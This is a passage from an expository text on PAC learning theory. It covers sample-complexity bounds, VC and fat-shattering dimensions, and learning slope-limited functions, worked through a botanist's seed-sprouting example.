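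*Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2014) reviews Nikolai Bakhvalov's 1959 work on the effect of such limits in a related problem, estimating the average of a function of d variables over a cube. If all derivatives up to order k are at most 1 in size, the smallest possible worst-case error with n function values shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/d). When k = 1 and the function has one variable, ten times as many values reduce the error about tenfold. With ten variables, it takes about a thousand times as many values just to halve the error.

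On the whole real line, even a known slope limit is not enough. The broken lines of the straight-line construction have slopes between -1 and 1, but no learner can handle them because the inputs are too far apart for the limit to matter. Geneson, Singh and Wang (2026), in *Online learning of smooth functions on ℝ*, study a version in which an opponent presents the inputs one at a time and the learner predicts each value before seeing it. They limit the total squared slope to 1. The opponent places each new input to the right of the last, at distances of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and lets the target either stay level or rise by 1, whichever is further from the prediction. Every prediction is off by at least 1/2, so the total error grows without bound, while the total squared slope is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If every new input must lie within 1 of an earlier one, a learner can keep the sum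 of its squared errors at or below 1.

### Choosing the inputs

Letting the learner choose its inputs, as the botanist could by setting the temperature in a greenhouse, makes hardly any difference in the tent construction. With m measurements the learner can look into at most m cells. These measurements give no information about the coins in the other cells, so the bound ¼ (1 − m/N) still holds.

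Choosing each measurement point based on earlier results doesn't help. Novak presents Bakhvalov's argument for this, which uses 2n bumps and n measurements. When the method is run on the function whose bumps all point upwards, at least n bumps contain no measured point. Turning n of these upside down gives a very different function, but the measured values stay the same, so the method chooses the same points and returns the same answer.

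Choosing the inputs avoids measuring some cells several times. With 100,000 cells, 100,000 well-placed measurements reveal every coin flip, whereas random inputs need about 1.2 million draws on average to reach every cell. The ratio grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of cells, and *Recovery of Sobolev functions restricted to iid sampling* (2021) uses the same logarithmic factor to compare random points with well-chosen ones for smooth functions. Choosing the inputs does not help against an opponent who learns the number of measurements first and then uses ten million cells.

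In *On the Learnability of Rich Function Classes*, Ratsaby and Maiorov (1999) consider a teacher who supplies random examples and a finite number of measured facts about the target, such as its total over each of several regions. They show that a finite sample is then enough to learn certain smooth classes that are too rich for the ordinary PAC framework. The measured facts act as additional prior information.

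### More data

More examples reduce the error for any particular row of tents. If the learner knows the cells and the shape of the tents, the smallest possible average error after m random examples is ¼ (1 − 1/N)ᵐ, which gives the following values.

| Number of cells N | m = 1,000 | m = 100,000 | m = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0919 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.2475 | 0.0920 | below 0.0001 |
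| 10 million | 0.2500 | 0.2475 | 0.0920 |

In every row the error falls towards 0, and in every column it climbs towards 1/4 as N grows. PAC learning requires a column in which all entries are small, and no such column exists. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to conflict with theorems that guarantee success in the limit, such as the result that the nearest-neighbour rule eventually learns any continuous function. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) resolves this conflict in the same way. The no-free-lunch theorems fix the sample size, while the limit theorems fix the target and let the sample grow.

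A thousand examples from a row of 100,000 tents look almost as random as a thousand from a row of ten million. Another million examples would be plenty for the first row but would barely reduce the error for the second.

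## Thresholds and conjunctions: Haussler's bounds on the number of examples

Classes much smaller than the class of all continuous functions can be learned from a modest number of examples. Suppose the botanist records ten yes/no attributes of each patch of ground, such as whether it is wet, sandy or shaded, and assumes that a *conjunction*, a rule like "wet and not shaded", decides whether seeds sprout there. A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each attribute, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions. The attributes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes/no functions on them, a number with 309 digits.

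### Bad functions that fit by luck

A learner is *consistent* if it always returns a function from the class that agrees with every example. For a finite class H, the same sample size is enough for every consistent learner, whatever the target and the distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) prove this in a few lines in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*.

Take one function whose error is above ε. Each random example contradicts it with probability greater than ε, so the probability that m independent examples all agree with it is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

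m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every function consistent with them has an error of at most ε. The learner can then return any of these functions.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Haussler's bound for conjunctions of ten attributes is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140 examples. For the class of all Boolean functions of those attributes, ln |H| is 1,024 × ln 2 ≈ 709.8, so the bound is about 7,130 examples, about seven times the number of possible inputs.

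The second figure is larger than necessary. If all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, about 1,650 random draws leave a fifth of them unseen, and a learner that memorises the examples and guesses the rest has an average error of 0.1. No learner does better on average over all labellings. But 1,650 is still about twelve times the 140 examples that suffice for conjunctions, and the difference grows quickly with the number of attributes.

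| Attributes | Possible inputs | Examples for conjunctions | Examples for all functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 85 | 252 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 140 | 7,128 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 250 | 7.27 million |

The sample size depends on the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the class adds only (ln 2)/ε examples, about seven at ε = 0.1. Adding one attribute triples the number of conjunctions, which adds about eleven examples at the same ε. It also squares the number of Boolean functions of the attributes, which roughly doubles the sample size for that class.

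Finding a conjunction that fits the sample is easy. Valiant's method from 1984 starts with all twenty possible conditions (wet, not wet, sandy, not sandy and so on) and removes every condition that fails on some patch where seeds sprouted. It never removes a condition of the true rule, so the guess is at least as strict as that rule and never wrongly predicts sprouting. If the true rule is "wet or sandy", no conjunction expresses it and the guarantee no longer applies. The botanist may then notice the problem, because she will probably eventually get a sample that no conjunction fits.

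### Haussler's measure of bias

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers described bias informally, for example as a restricted language for rules or a preference for simple ones. Haussler's 1986 conference paper, *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, argued that one can express the strength of a bias as a number that directly determines how many examples a learner needs. This number is the VC dimension of the *effective hypothesis space*, the set of all functions the learner might return for a given kind of target and sample size. A lower number means a stronger bias. *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Haussler, 1988) set out the idea at greater length in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

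This definition treats a preference like a restriction. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no attributes and the target is a conjunction of three conditions. By the finite-class formula, a learner that may return any conjunction needs about 11,000 examples. A learner that always returns the shortest conjunction that fits the examples will never return one with more than three conditions, because the target itself fits. Only about 1.33 billion conjunctions are that short, so the formula gives about 240 examples. The preference for short conjunctions reduces the sample by a factor of 46, although the learner excludes no conjunction in advance.

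Haussler proved that finding the shortest conjunction is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all cases unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. He therefore analysed a greedy method, which considers only conditions that all positive examples satisfy. It adds the condition that rules out the most negative examples, then repeats this with the negative examples that remain. If the target has p conditions and there are m examples, the resulting conjunction has at most about p ln m + 1 conditions. For p = 3 and m = 1,220 that is 22 conditions, and by the finite-class formula 1,220 examples are enough. The greedy method uses about five times as many examples as the ideal learner, but only a ninth as many as a learner with no preference.

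Haussler later described a general tradeoff between the number of examples and the amount of computation a learner needs. A larger class may make it easier to find a function that fits the examples, but more examples are then needed for a good fit to be meaningful.

### One cut-off on the real line

Now suppose that seeds sprout at every temperature at or above some unknown cut-off θ. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, so ln |H| is infinite and the finite-class formula gives no bound on the number of examples. A direct argument does give a bound, using a learner that returns any cut-off between the warmest example where seeds failed to sprout and the coolest where they sprouted.

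Starting at θ, mark off a strip to the left that is just wide enough to have probability ε, and do the same to the right. A guess has an error above ε only if it lies beyond the far end of one of these strips, and this can happen only if that strip contains no example. (If the temperatures on one side have a total probability below ε, no guess on that side can have an error above ε.) Each strip is empty with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm), so the probability of a bad guess is at most 2e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

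m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ),

which is 10 × ln 40, or about 37 examples.

A learner that places its cut-off at the coolest "yes" can only err to the right, so the factor 2 disappears. Its probability of choosing a bad cut-off is at most 0.9ᵐ, which drops below 0.05 at m = 29. No learner can succeed with 28. The opponent gives 20 °C a probability just under 0.9 and 10 °C the rest. With probability about 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052, all 28 examples are at 20 °C and labelled "yes". The learner then has to guess the label at 10 °C, and some cut-off makes either guess wrong. So 29 is the exact number for cut-offs. Blumer and colleagues use the same two-point argument to show that nearly every class needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, which is about 27 here.

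### The VC dimension

An infinite class can be learnable if it produces only a small fraction of the possible labellings of any large sample. For example, cut-offs produce only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of 100 different temperatures. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If this dimension d is finite, the class produces at most (em/d)ᵈ labellings of m inputs, where e ≈ 2.718 and m is at least d.

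Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single temperature either yes or no, but none can label the cooler of two temperatures yes and the warmer no. Intervals have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points in every possible way, but none can label three points yes, no, yes in order.

Blumer and colleagues illustrate rectangles with the idea of a man of "medium build", who weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5 feet 4 and 6 feet tall. On a chart of weight against height, this is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Such rectangles can pick out any subset of four points at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond, so the class shatters them. No five points can be shattered, because a rectangle that contains a highest, a lowest, a leftmost and a rightmost point must also contain the rest. The VC dimension is therefore 4. By the same reasoning, boxes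 in n dimensions have VC dimension 2n.

A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log₂ |H|, because shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ functions. For conjunctions of ten attributes, this gives at most 15. The dimension is at least 10, because conjunctions shatter the ten inputs that each lack exactly one attribute. For any subset of these inputs, a conjunction that requires the attributes the other inputs lack accepts the subset and rejects the others.

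The number of functions in a class can greatly overstate its variety. For example, a scoring rule might give each of 1,000 yes/no attributes a weight and answer yes if the total reaches a threshold. Such rules define at least 2⁴⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰ different functions, so the finite-class formula gives at least 3.46 million examples at ε = 0.1. The class has VC dimension at most 1,001, and the VC formula below gives about 562,000 examples.

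### The theorem of 1989

Blumer and colleagues proved that a class of yes/no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, every consistent learner succeeds with

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this general bound is far larger than the direct arguments require. The direct figures for intervals and rectangles come from the strip argument, applied to the learner that returns the smallest interval or rectangle containing all positive examples.

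| Class | VC dimension | Direct argument | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | 1 | 37 | 562 |
| Intervals | 2 | 74 | 1,124 |
| Rectangles | 4 | 176 | 2,248 |

The proof has to deal with infinitely many bad functions, and it does so by adding an imaginary second sample.

Suppose some function with error above ε agrees with all m examples, and we draw another m. If m is at least 2/ε, this function makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second sample with probability above 1/2. The probability that such a function exists is therefore less than twice the probability that some function makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εm/2 on the second.

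All 2m examples come independently from the same distribution, so shuffling them changes no probabilities. If a function makes k mistakes on the 2m examples, a random shuffle puts all k into the second half with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For k ≥ εm/2, this probability is at most 2^(−εm/2).

Functions that make the same mistakes on the 2m inputs now count as one, so the number of cases is at most (2em/d)ᵈ. The probability of a bad function that fits is therefore below

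2 × (2em/d)ᵈ × 2^(−εm/2).

The middle factor grows like a power of m and the last one shrinks exponentially, so the product is below δ for large enough m. If the VC dimension is infinite, the number of cases can be 2²ᵐ, which grows faster than the last factor shrinks, so the bound is above 1 for every m.

Part of the excess for cut-offs comes from rounding. Cut-offs produce exactly 2m + 1 labellings of 2m different temperatures, and using this number in the same proof gives 291 examples instead of 562. The rest comes from the method. The last factor is e^(−0.35εm), which shrinks more slowly than the direct argument's e^(−εm). The proof also treats every pattern of mistakes as a separate risk, although neighbouring cut-offs tend to fail together.

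The theorem needs a technical condition, which practically every class of interest in machine learning meets. Blumer and colleagues give an example of a learner that fails without it. If we accept the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, we can order the numbers from 0 to 1 so that each comes after only countably many others. The cut-offs in this order have VC dimension 1. Let the target be "no" everywhere and the inputs uniformly distributed. A learner that answers "yes" to everything after its last example in this order agrees with all its examples. But it answers "no" only on a countable set, which has probability zero, so its error is 1 whatever the sample size.

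### A lower bound for every learner

An upper bound that goes to infinity does not prove that learning is impossible, because the proof might simply be wasteful. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989), removed this doubt. For ε up to 1/8, δ up to 1/100 and a class of VC dimension d of at least 2, they showed that every learner needs at least

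(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples, even with unlimited computing power and even if its guess may lie outside the class.

The proof is a sharper version of the no-free-lunch argument. It takes d inputs that the class shatters, gives one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Most examples fall on the common input and are useless. With (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, only about (d − 1)/4 are expected to fall on the rare inputs, so a sample will often leave at least half of these unseen. Averaged over all labelings of the shattered inputs, the learner mislabels half of the unseen ones, so its average error on such samples is at least 8ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2ε. We can assume the learner knows the label of the common input, so its error never exceeds 8ε. Some target therefore produces an error above ε on more than a seventh of such samples. The bound has a factor of 1/ε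 because only a fraction 8ε of the examples are expected to fall on the rare inputs.

The botanist's rules with at most s separate temperature ranges have VC dimension 2s. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound on the number of examples is about 0.62s and the upper bound is about 1,124s. For a thousand ranges, the required number is between 625 and 1.12 million. Although the bounds are far apart, both grow in proportion to s. If the botanist sets no limit on the number of ranges, no sample size meets the lower bound, which agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem.

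Blumer and colleagues point out that rules with any number of ranges can still be learned in practice if the sample size can grow with the number of ranges in the true rule. Their learner needs relatively few examples when the true rule has few ranges.

For some classes, such as conjunctions of n attributes, the lower bound matches the number of examples that known learners need, up to a constant factor. Conjunctions have VC dimension at least n, and ln |H| is only about 1.1n, so both bounds grow like (n + ln(1/δ))/ε.

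### The one-inclusion graph

In general, the 1989 upper bound contains a factor of log(1/ε) that the lower bound lacks. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some learner could always avoid this factor. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed that consistent learners that return functions from the class cannot always avoid it, and proposed a method that instead predicts one label at a time.

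The learner takes the n training inputs and the new input, ignores the labels, and lists all labellings of these n + 1 inputs that the class can produce. Joining two labellings by a line whenever they differ at exactly one input gives the *one-inclusion graph*. For three temperatures and the class of cut-offs, this graph is a chain of four labellings: no-no-no, no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes. The learner then gives every line a direction, still without using any labels. If the training labels don't determine the new label, exactly two labellings fit them, and a line joins these two. The learner predicts the new input's label in the labelling that the line points to.

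The prediction is wrong only if the line points away from the true labelling. All n + 1 inputs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the probability of a mistake is the number of lines pointing away from the true labelling, divided by n + 1. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that one can always choose the directions so that at most d lines point away from any labelling, which limits the expected error to d/(n + 1). In the chain for cut-offs, pointing every line towards the labelling with fewer yeses achieves this and gives the learner that places its cut-off at the coolest "yes".

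A small average error does not rule out an occasional very large one, and the PAC definition requires a guarantee with probability 1 − δ. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion graph algorithm also gives the best possible guarantee of this kind. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) disproved this with a choice of directions for the graph's edges that limits the average error but concentrates the mistakes on a few samples.

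Their simplest example uses functions that answer yes on at most one whole number. The target answers no everywhere, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 2n with equal probability, and for simplicity the n training inputs are all different. For any n + 1 inputs, one line may point away from the true labelling, so the learner may wrongly predict yes on one of them when it is the new input. Call a training set bad if its sum leaves a chosen remainder on division by 2n + 1. Any n + 1 inputs contain at most one bad training set, because removing different numbers leaves sums with different remainders. One can therefore direct the lines so that after a bad training set the learner wrongly predicts yes on every unseen input, which is half of all inputs. For some choice of remainder, at least one training set in 2n + 1 is bad. With n = 50, the learner then has an error of 1/2 on about one sample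 in a hundred, although its average error is at most 1/51.

Aden-Ali and colleagues extend this to intervals and half-planes. Their result concerns badly chosen directions, but for intervals there are also good directions. The learner that returns the shortest interval containing the positive examples is a version of the same method and achieves the best possible rate.

### Majority votes and the optimal bound

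Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, had already answered the question of 1989. He constructed a learner that needs a number of examples of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

which matches the lower bounds up to a constant factor. His learner trains many consistent functions on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. The main idea comes from Hans Simon. Suppose one function is wrong on a region of noticeable probability. A second, independent sample will contain many examples from this region, so a function that fits the second sample will be wrong on only a small part of it. The two functions therefore rarely make the same mistake.

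Hanneke's construction is complicated, and others have looked for simpler ones. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that the optimal rate is also achieved by bagging, a common method from 1996 that trains on random resamples of the data and takes a vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (June 2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the same for an even simpler method, which splits the examples into three equal blocks, trains one consistent function on each, and takes the majority answer. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three functions are wrong. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy also mention optimal learners based on the one-inclusion graph, which Aden-Ali, Zhivotovskiy and two others published in 2023.

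A majority vote can lie outside the class. Suppose the shortest intervals that fit the three blocks are 10 to 14, 13 to 18 and 17 to 20 °C. Two of them overlap from 13 to 14 °C and two from 17 to 18 °C, so the majority vote gives two separate ranges instead of one interval. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that learners that must return a function from the class cannot reach the optimal rate in general.

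These results concern the form of the bound. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy guarantee an error of at most 10⁷ × (d + ln(1/δ))/n after n examples. For a single cut-off with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires 400 million examples, although 29 are enough. Because the logarithm it removes grows so slowly, their formula gives a smaller number than the one from 1989 only if ε is below about 2^(−1,250,000). They do not claim that the constant is close to the true one, and the method itself probably needs far fewer examples than the bound requires.

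All these bounds assume that the labels are correct and that the target belongs to the class. Without these assumptions, the learner can only try to come close to the best function in the class. Zou (2026) reports in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* that the optimal number of examples then grows like (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The additional factor of 1/ε is 10 when ε = 0.1. Haussler considered even the bounds for correct labels too pessimistic for practical use and went on to study average errors under a known probability distribution over targets.

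## Continuous functions with a known slope limit

Suppose the soil temperatures lie between 0 and 40 °C, and the botanist knows that the fraction of sprouting seeds never changes by more than 0.25 per degree. If we rescale the temperatures to run from 0 to 1, changing the input by t changes the output by at most 10t. The number 10 is a *slope limit*, or Lipschitz constant, written L. For any fixed L, the functions on this interval with values between 0 and 1 and slope limit L form a PAC learnable class.

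### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple learner for this class. It predicts the label of the closest training input. If that input is a distance t away, the error is at most Lt. The average error is therefore at most L times the average distance from a new input to its nearest training input.

The m training inputs and the new input together make m + 1 points, and, as with the one-inclusion graph, each is equally likely to be the new one. The expected distance from the new input to its nearest example therefore equals the expected average distance from each of the m + 1 points to its nearest neighbour.

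Now sort the points from left to right. Each point except the last is at most as far from its nearest neighbour as from the next point on its right. These gaps do not overlap, so together they add up to at most 1. The last point is at most 1 away from its neighbour. All the distances therefore add up to at most 2, their average is at most 2/(m + 1), and

expected error ≤ 2L/(m + 1).

With L = 10, the expected error is at most 0.1 after 199 examples. With L = 1,000, where the fraction could go from 0 to 1 within 0.04 °C, reaching that bound takes 19,999 examples.

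A closer count removes the factor of 2. The argument counts the last gap twice, but it could instead count any other gap twice by measuring from each point left of that gap to its right neighbor and from each point right of it to its left neighbor. The smallest of the m gaps is at most 1/m, so the distances total at most 1 + 1/m. Dividing by m + 1 gives an expected error of at most L/m, so 100 and 10,000 examples are enough. These figures hold for the worst distribution. If the temperatures are uniformly distributed, the expected error for L = 10 is at most about 0.025 after 199 examples.

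The PAC definition also requires the probability that the error exceeds ε to be at most δ. This probability is at most the expected error divided by ε, so L/(εδ) examples are enough. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 examples when δ = 0.05 and 100,000 when δ = 0.001.

For small δ, a different argument shows that far fewer examples are enough. Cut the interval into 200 cells of equal width. In a cell that contains an example, the rule is off by at most 10/200 = 0.05. If the cells without examples have a total probability of at most 0.05, they add at most another 0.05. Any set of cells with a higher total probability contains none of the m examples with probability below e^(−0.05m). There are 2²⁰⁰ sets of cells, so the probability that at least one such set contains no examples is below 2²⁰⁰e^(−0.05m). For δ = 0.001, 2,911 examples are therefore enough.

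### How many examples are necessary

The earlier rows of tents show that the number of examples has to grow with L. With slope limit L, a tent of height 1 is at least 2/L wide, so at most L/2 tents fit into the interval. For L = 1,000 and uniformly distributed inputs, the earlier lower bound on the expected error becomes ¼ (1 − m/500), which falls to 0.1 at m = 300 examples.

An opponent who also chooses the distribution can do better. Let L be a whole number and take the L + 1 points 0, 1/L, 2/L, …, 1. At each point a coin toss decides whether the target is 0 or 1, and straight lines with slopes of at most L join the values. One point gets probability 1 − 4ε and the other L points share the remaining 4ε equally. Each of these rare points is still unseen after m examples with probability at least 1 − 4εm/L, and at an unseen point any guess has an expected miss of at least 1/2. Therefore

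expected error ≥ 2ε (1 − 4εm/L),

which is above ε whenever m is below L/(8ε). An expected error of 0.1 takes at least 13 examples for L = 10 and at least 1,250 for L = 1,000. The upper bound of L/ε is eight times as large, so for every L and every ε up to 1/4 the required number is known to within a factor of eight.

If the botanist knows only that some slope limit exists, no sample size is enough, because for any m the opponent can choose an L above 8εm. She can still use the nearest-neighbour rule, which doesn't depend on L, but she can't say in advance how many examples will be enough.

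The learner cannot get L from the examples either. If two patches 0.1 °C apart have sprouting fractions of 0.3 and 0.8, the slope reaches at least 5 per degree somewhere between them. But no finite set of examples gives an upper limit on the slope, since the function could have a narrow tent between any two of them. L has to come from other knowledge, such as how seeds respond to heat.

L depends on the range of temperatures as much as on the slope limit. A limit of 0.25 per degree gives L = 10 over 40 degrees and L = 20 over 80 degrees. Over the whole real line L is infinite, so a slope limit alone did not help there.

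### Haussler's extension to real-valued functions

The argument about gaps works only for functions of a particular kind. In 1992 Haussler extended the PAC framework to real-valued functions in general. In his version, an example consists of an input and an outcome drawn from an unknown joint distribution, so the same input can lead to different outcomes. The learner chooses an action for each input, and a *loss function* assigns a loss to each pair of action and outcome. One of his examples is a doctor whose misdiagnoses differ in how much harm they do. Because outcomes may be partly random, there may be no function with zero loss, and the learner only has to come close to the smallest expected loss in its class. The original PAC model is the special case in which a target function in the class determines the outcome and every wrong answer has a loss of 1.

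Haussler analysed empirical risk minimisation using the average loss instead of the number of mistakes. Here too, the sample has to give a good estimate for every function in the class at once. For an infinite class, he used a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is close to one in the set. The size of this set replaces the number of functions in the analysis of a finite class.

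To limit the size of the set, he used the *pseudo-dimension*, which he adapted from the statistician David Pollard. A class of functions shatters d inputs if, for some choice of a reference value for each input, its functions produce every combination of "above" and "not above" those values. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of inputs the class can shatter. For yes/no functions it equals the VC dimension. The weighted sums of d fixed functions have pseudo-dimension d if none of the fixed functions is a weighted sum of the others. Straight lines ax + b therefore have pseudo-dimension 2, and polynomials of degree at most 10 have pseudo-dimension 11.

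Take a class with values between 0 and 1 and pseudo-dimension d, and any example distribution. Fewer than

2 × ((2e/η) ln(2e/η))ᵈ

functions are then enough to come within an average distance η of every function in the class. For straight lines cut off at 0 and 1, with η = 0.1, this is about 94,400 functions.

Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, give a convenient form of Haussler's sample bound. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and have pseudo-dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss is within ε of the expected loss for every function in the class, provided that

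m ≥ (64/ε²)(2d ln(16e/ε) + ln(8/δ)).

Suppose the botanist plants a single seed in each patch, records only whether it sprouts, and assumes that the probability of sprouting follows a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, 1 or 0. Kearns and Schapire show that the losses then have the same pseudo-dimension as the functions, here at most 2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 188,000 seeds. Haussler thought his bounds too crude for choosing sample sizes in practice.

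The factor 1/ε² comes from random outcomes. For the case where some function in the class has zero loss, Haussler used a relative measure of error to replace this factor with 1/ε. For yes/no functions, this recovered the 1989 bound, apart from constants.

Haussler applied the theory to feedforward neural networks. Such a network passes its input through layers of units, each of which typically takes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed function to the result. Learning means adjusting the weights. Haussler showed that a number of examples proportional to the number of weights is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor.

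Haussler's proof for smooth units needs a slope limit on every unit after the first layer, because otherwise a small difference in one layer could become a large one in the next. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of this limit, whereas for the botanist's class it is proportional to L. This is because a fixed list of weights describes the whole network, while a function limited only in slope can make about L independent moves up or down. For units that jump between two values, he got a similar bound without any slope limit.

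### Slope-limited functions have infinite pseudo-dimension

Haussler's bound gives no guarantee for the botanist's class because the class has infinite pseudo-dimension. For any number d of evenly spaced inputs in the interval, a function in the class can lie above or below the reference value 1/2 by L/(2(d − 1)) at each input, in any combination. Neighbouring values then differ by at most L/(d − 1) over a distance of 1/(d − 1), so the slope need not exceed L. If these deviations would take the values outside the range from 0 to 1, smaller ones also work. The class therefore shatters sets of every size.

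This is true even for L = 0.001, although a single example then determines the whole function to within 0.001. A finite pseudo-dimension is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary. Haussler knew of this gap and listed classes of smooth functions among the topics a complete treatment would have to include.

However, the pseudo-dimension ignores the size of the differences. With L = 10 and a million and one inputs, the functions that shatter them stay within 0.000005 of 1/2, so a learner that always answers 1/2 is off by at most that much. In a simpler case from Kearns and Schapire, the class of all functions that take only two values, say 0.49 and 0.51, shatters every set of inputs. But the constant 0.5 is within 0.01 of every function in the class, and a learner needs no examples to find it.

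### The fat-shattering dimension

Kearns and Schapire studied problems like that of a meteorologist who predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain and then sees only whether it rains. For these problems they defined shattering with a margin, which is the basis of the *fat-shattering dimension*. The dimension at margin γ is defined like the pseudo-dimension, except that the functions must lie at least γ above or below every reference value.

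For functions with slope limit L, the dimension is L/(2γ) + 1, rounded down to a whole number, for any γ up to 1/2. Let two neighbouring shattered inputs have reference values r and s. Some function is at least γ above r at the first and at least γ below s at the second, so it falls by at least 2γ + r − s. Another function does the opposite and rises by at least 2γ + s − r. One of these changes is at least 2γ, so the inputs are at least 2γ/L apart, and at most L/(2γ) + 1 of them fit into the interval. The class shatters that many, rounded down, when all reference values are 1/2 and the inputs are exactly 2γ/L apart.

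| Margin γ | Dimension for L = 10 | Dimension for L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5,001 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 50,001 |

The dimension is finite at every margin and grows without bound as the margin shrinks. At γ = 1/2 it equals L + 1, the number of points the opponent used in the lower bound. For the class of all continuous functions, it is infinite at every margin up to 1/2.

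Kearns and Schapire proved that learning a class takes at least about 0.18d examples if the class shatters d inputs with a margin larger than the required precision. The bound applies to learners that see only yes/no outcomes and have to estimate the probabilities behind them. For a slope limit of L = 1,000 and a precision of 0.1, it is about 900 examples. Kearns and Schapire left open whether a finite dimension at every margin is also enough for learning.

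### What a finite dimension guarantees

Alon, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler (1997) proved that it is in *Scale-sensitive dimensions, uniform convergence, and learnability*. By their main theorem, for a class of functions with values between 0 and 1, the sample averages of all the functions approach their true averages together, at a rate that holds for every distribution, exactly when the fat-shattering dimension of the class is finite at every margin.

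One direction uses the same idea as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the class shatters sets of every size with margin γ and, for simplicity, with one common reference value. For a sample size n, the opponent chooses the uniform distribution on a shattered set much larger than n. Some function in the class is then at least γ below the reference value on the whole sample and at least γ above it on the rest of the set, so its sample average is below its true mean by almost 2γ or more.

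For the other direction, Alon and colleagues round the values to a fixed number of levels. They then count how many functions on n inputs there can be if every two must differ by at least two levels on some input. Without any restriction, this number can grow exponentially with n. If the dimension is finite, it grows at most like n raised to a multiple of log n. The probability that a given function has a misleading average shrinks exponentially, which is fast enough to outweigh this growth. As in the proof for yes/no functions, the probability that any of the functions has a misleading average therefore goes to zero as n grows.

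It follows that a class with finite dimension at every margin is learnable in Haussler's setting, where the labels need not come from any function in the class. Anderson and Benedikt (2025), in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects*, state that the converse also holds, and that strictly more classes are learnable when the labels are exact.

These general theorems require far more examples than the direct argument. The sample bound of Alon and colleagues uses the dimension at margin ε/24, and for L = 10 and ε = 0.1 that dimension is 1,201. A bound that Peter Bartlett and Philip Long published in 1998 uses the margin ε/5, where the dimension is 251 for the same L and ε.

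The same work contains a bound for exact labels. If d is the fat-shattering dimension at margin γ with one common reference value for all inputs, some learner has an expected error of at most

d/(m + 1) + γ

after m examples. The learner treats the prediction as a long list of yes/no questions. For each threshold on a fine grid between 0 and 1, it predicts whether the target lies above the threshold at the new input, and ignores examples whose labels are within γ of it. For each threshold, the probability of a wrong answer is at most d/(m + 1), not counting cases where the true value is within γ of the threshold. The learner's final guess is the fraction of thresholds that received a yes.

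The 1998 learner instead used a binary search over the thresholds. Aden-Ali and three colleagues pointed out a flaw in its proof. The guarantee for each yes/no question holds only if the threshold does not depend on the new input, but a binary search picks its next threshold based on the answers for that input. Bartlett and Long (2023), in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, repaired the proof by asking about all thresholds at once, which also halved the first term of the bound.

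For L = 10 and γ = 0.05 the dimension is 101, and the bound falls to 0.1 at 2,019 examples, about twenty times as many as the direct argument needs. Bartlett and Long also proved lower bounds implying that no general bound of this kind can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. The direct argument needs fewer examples because it uses the shape of the functions as well as their dimension.

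### Functions that may jump

Suppose the botanist doesn't know a slope limit but knows that, over the temperatures she studies, warmer soil never reduces the fraction that sprouts. Her class contains all non-decreasing functions with values between 0 and 1. Such a function may have many jumps, such as one from 0.2 to 0.9 at 14.37 °C.

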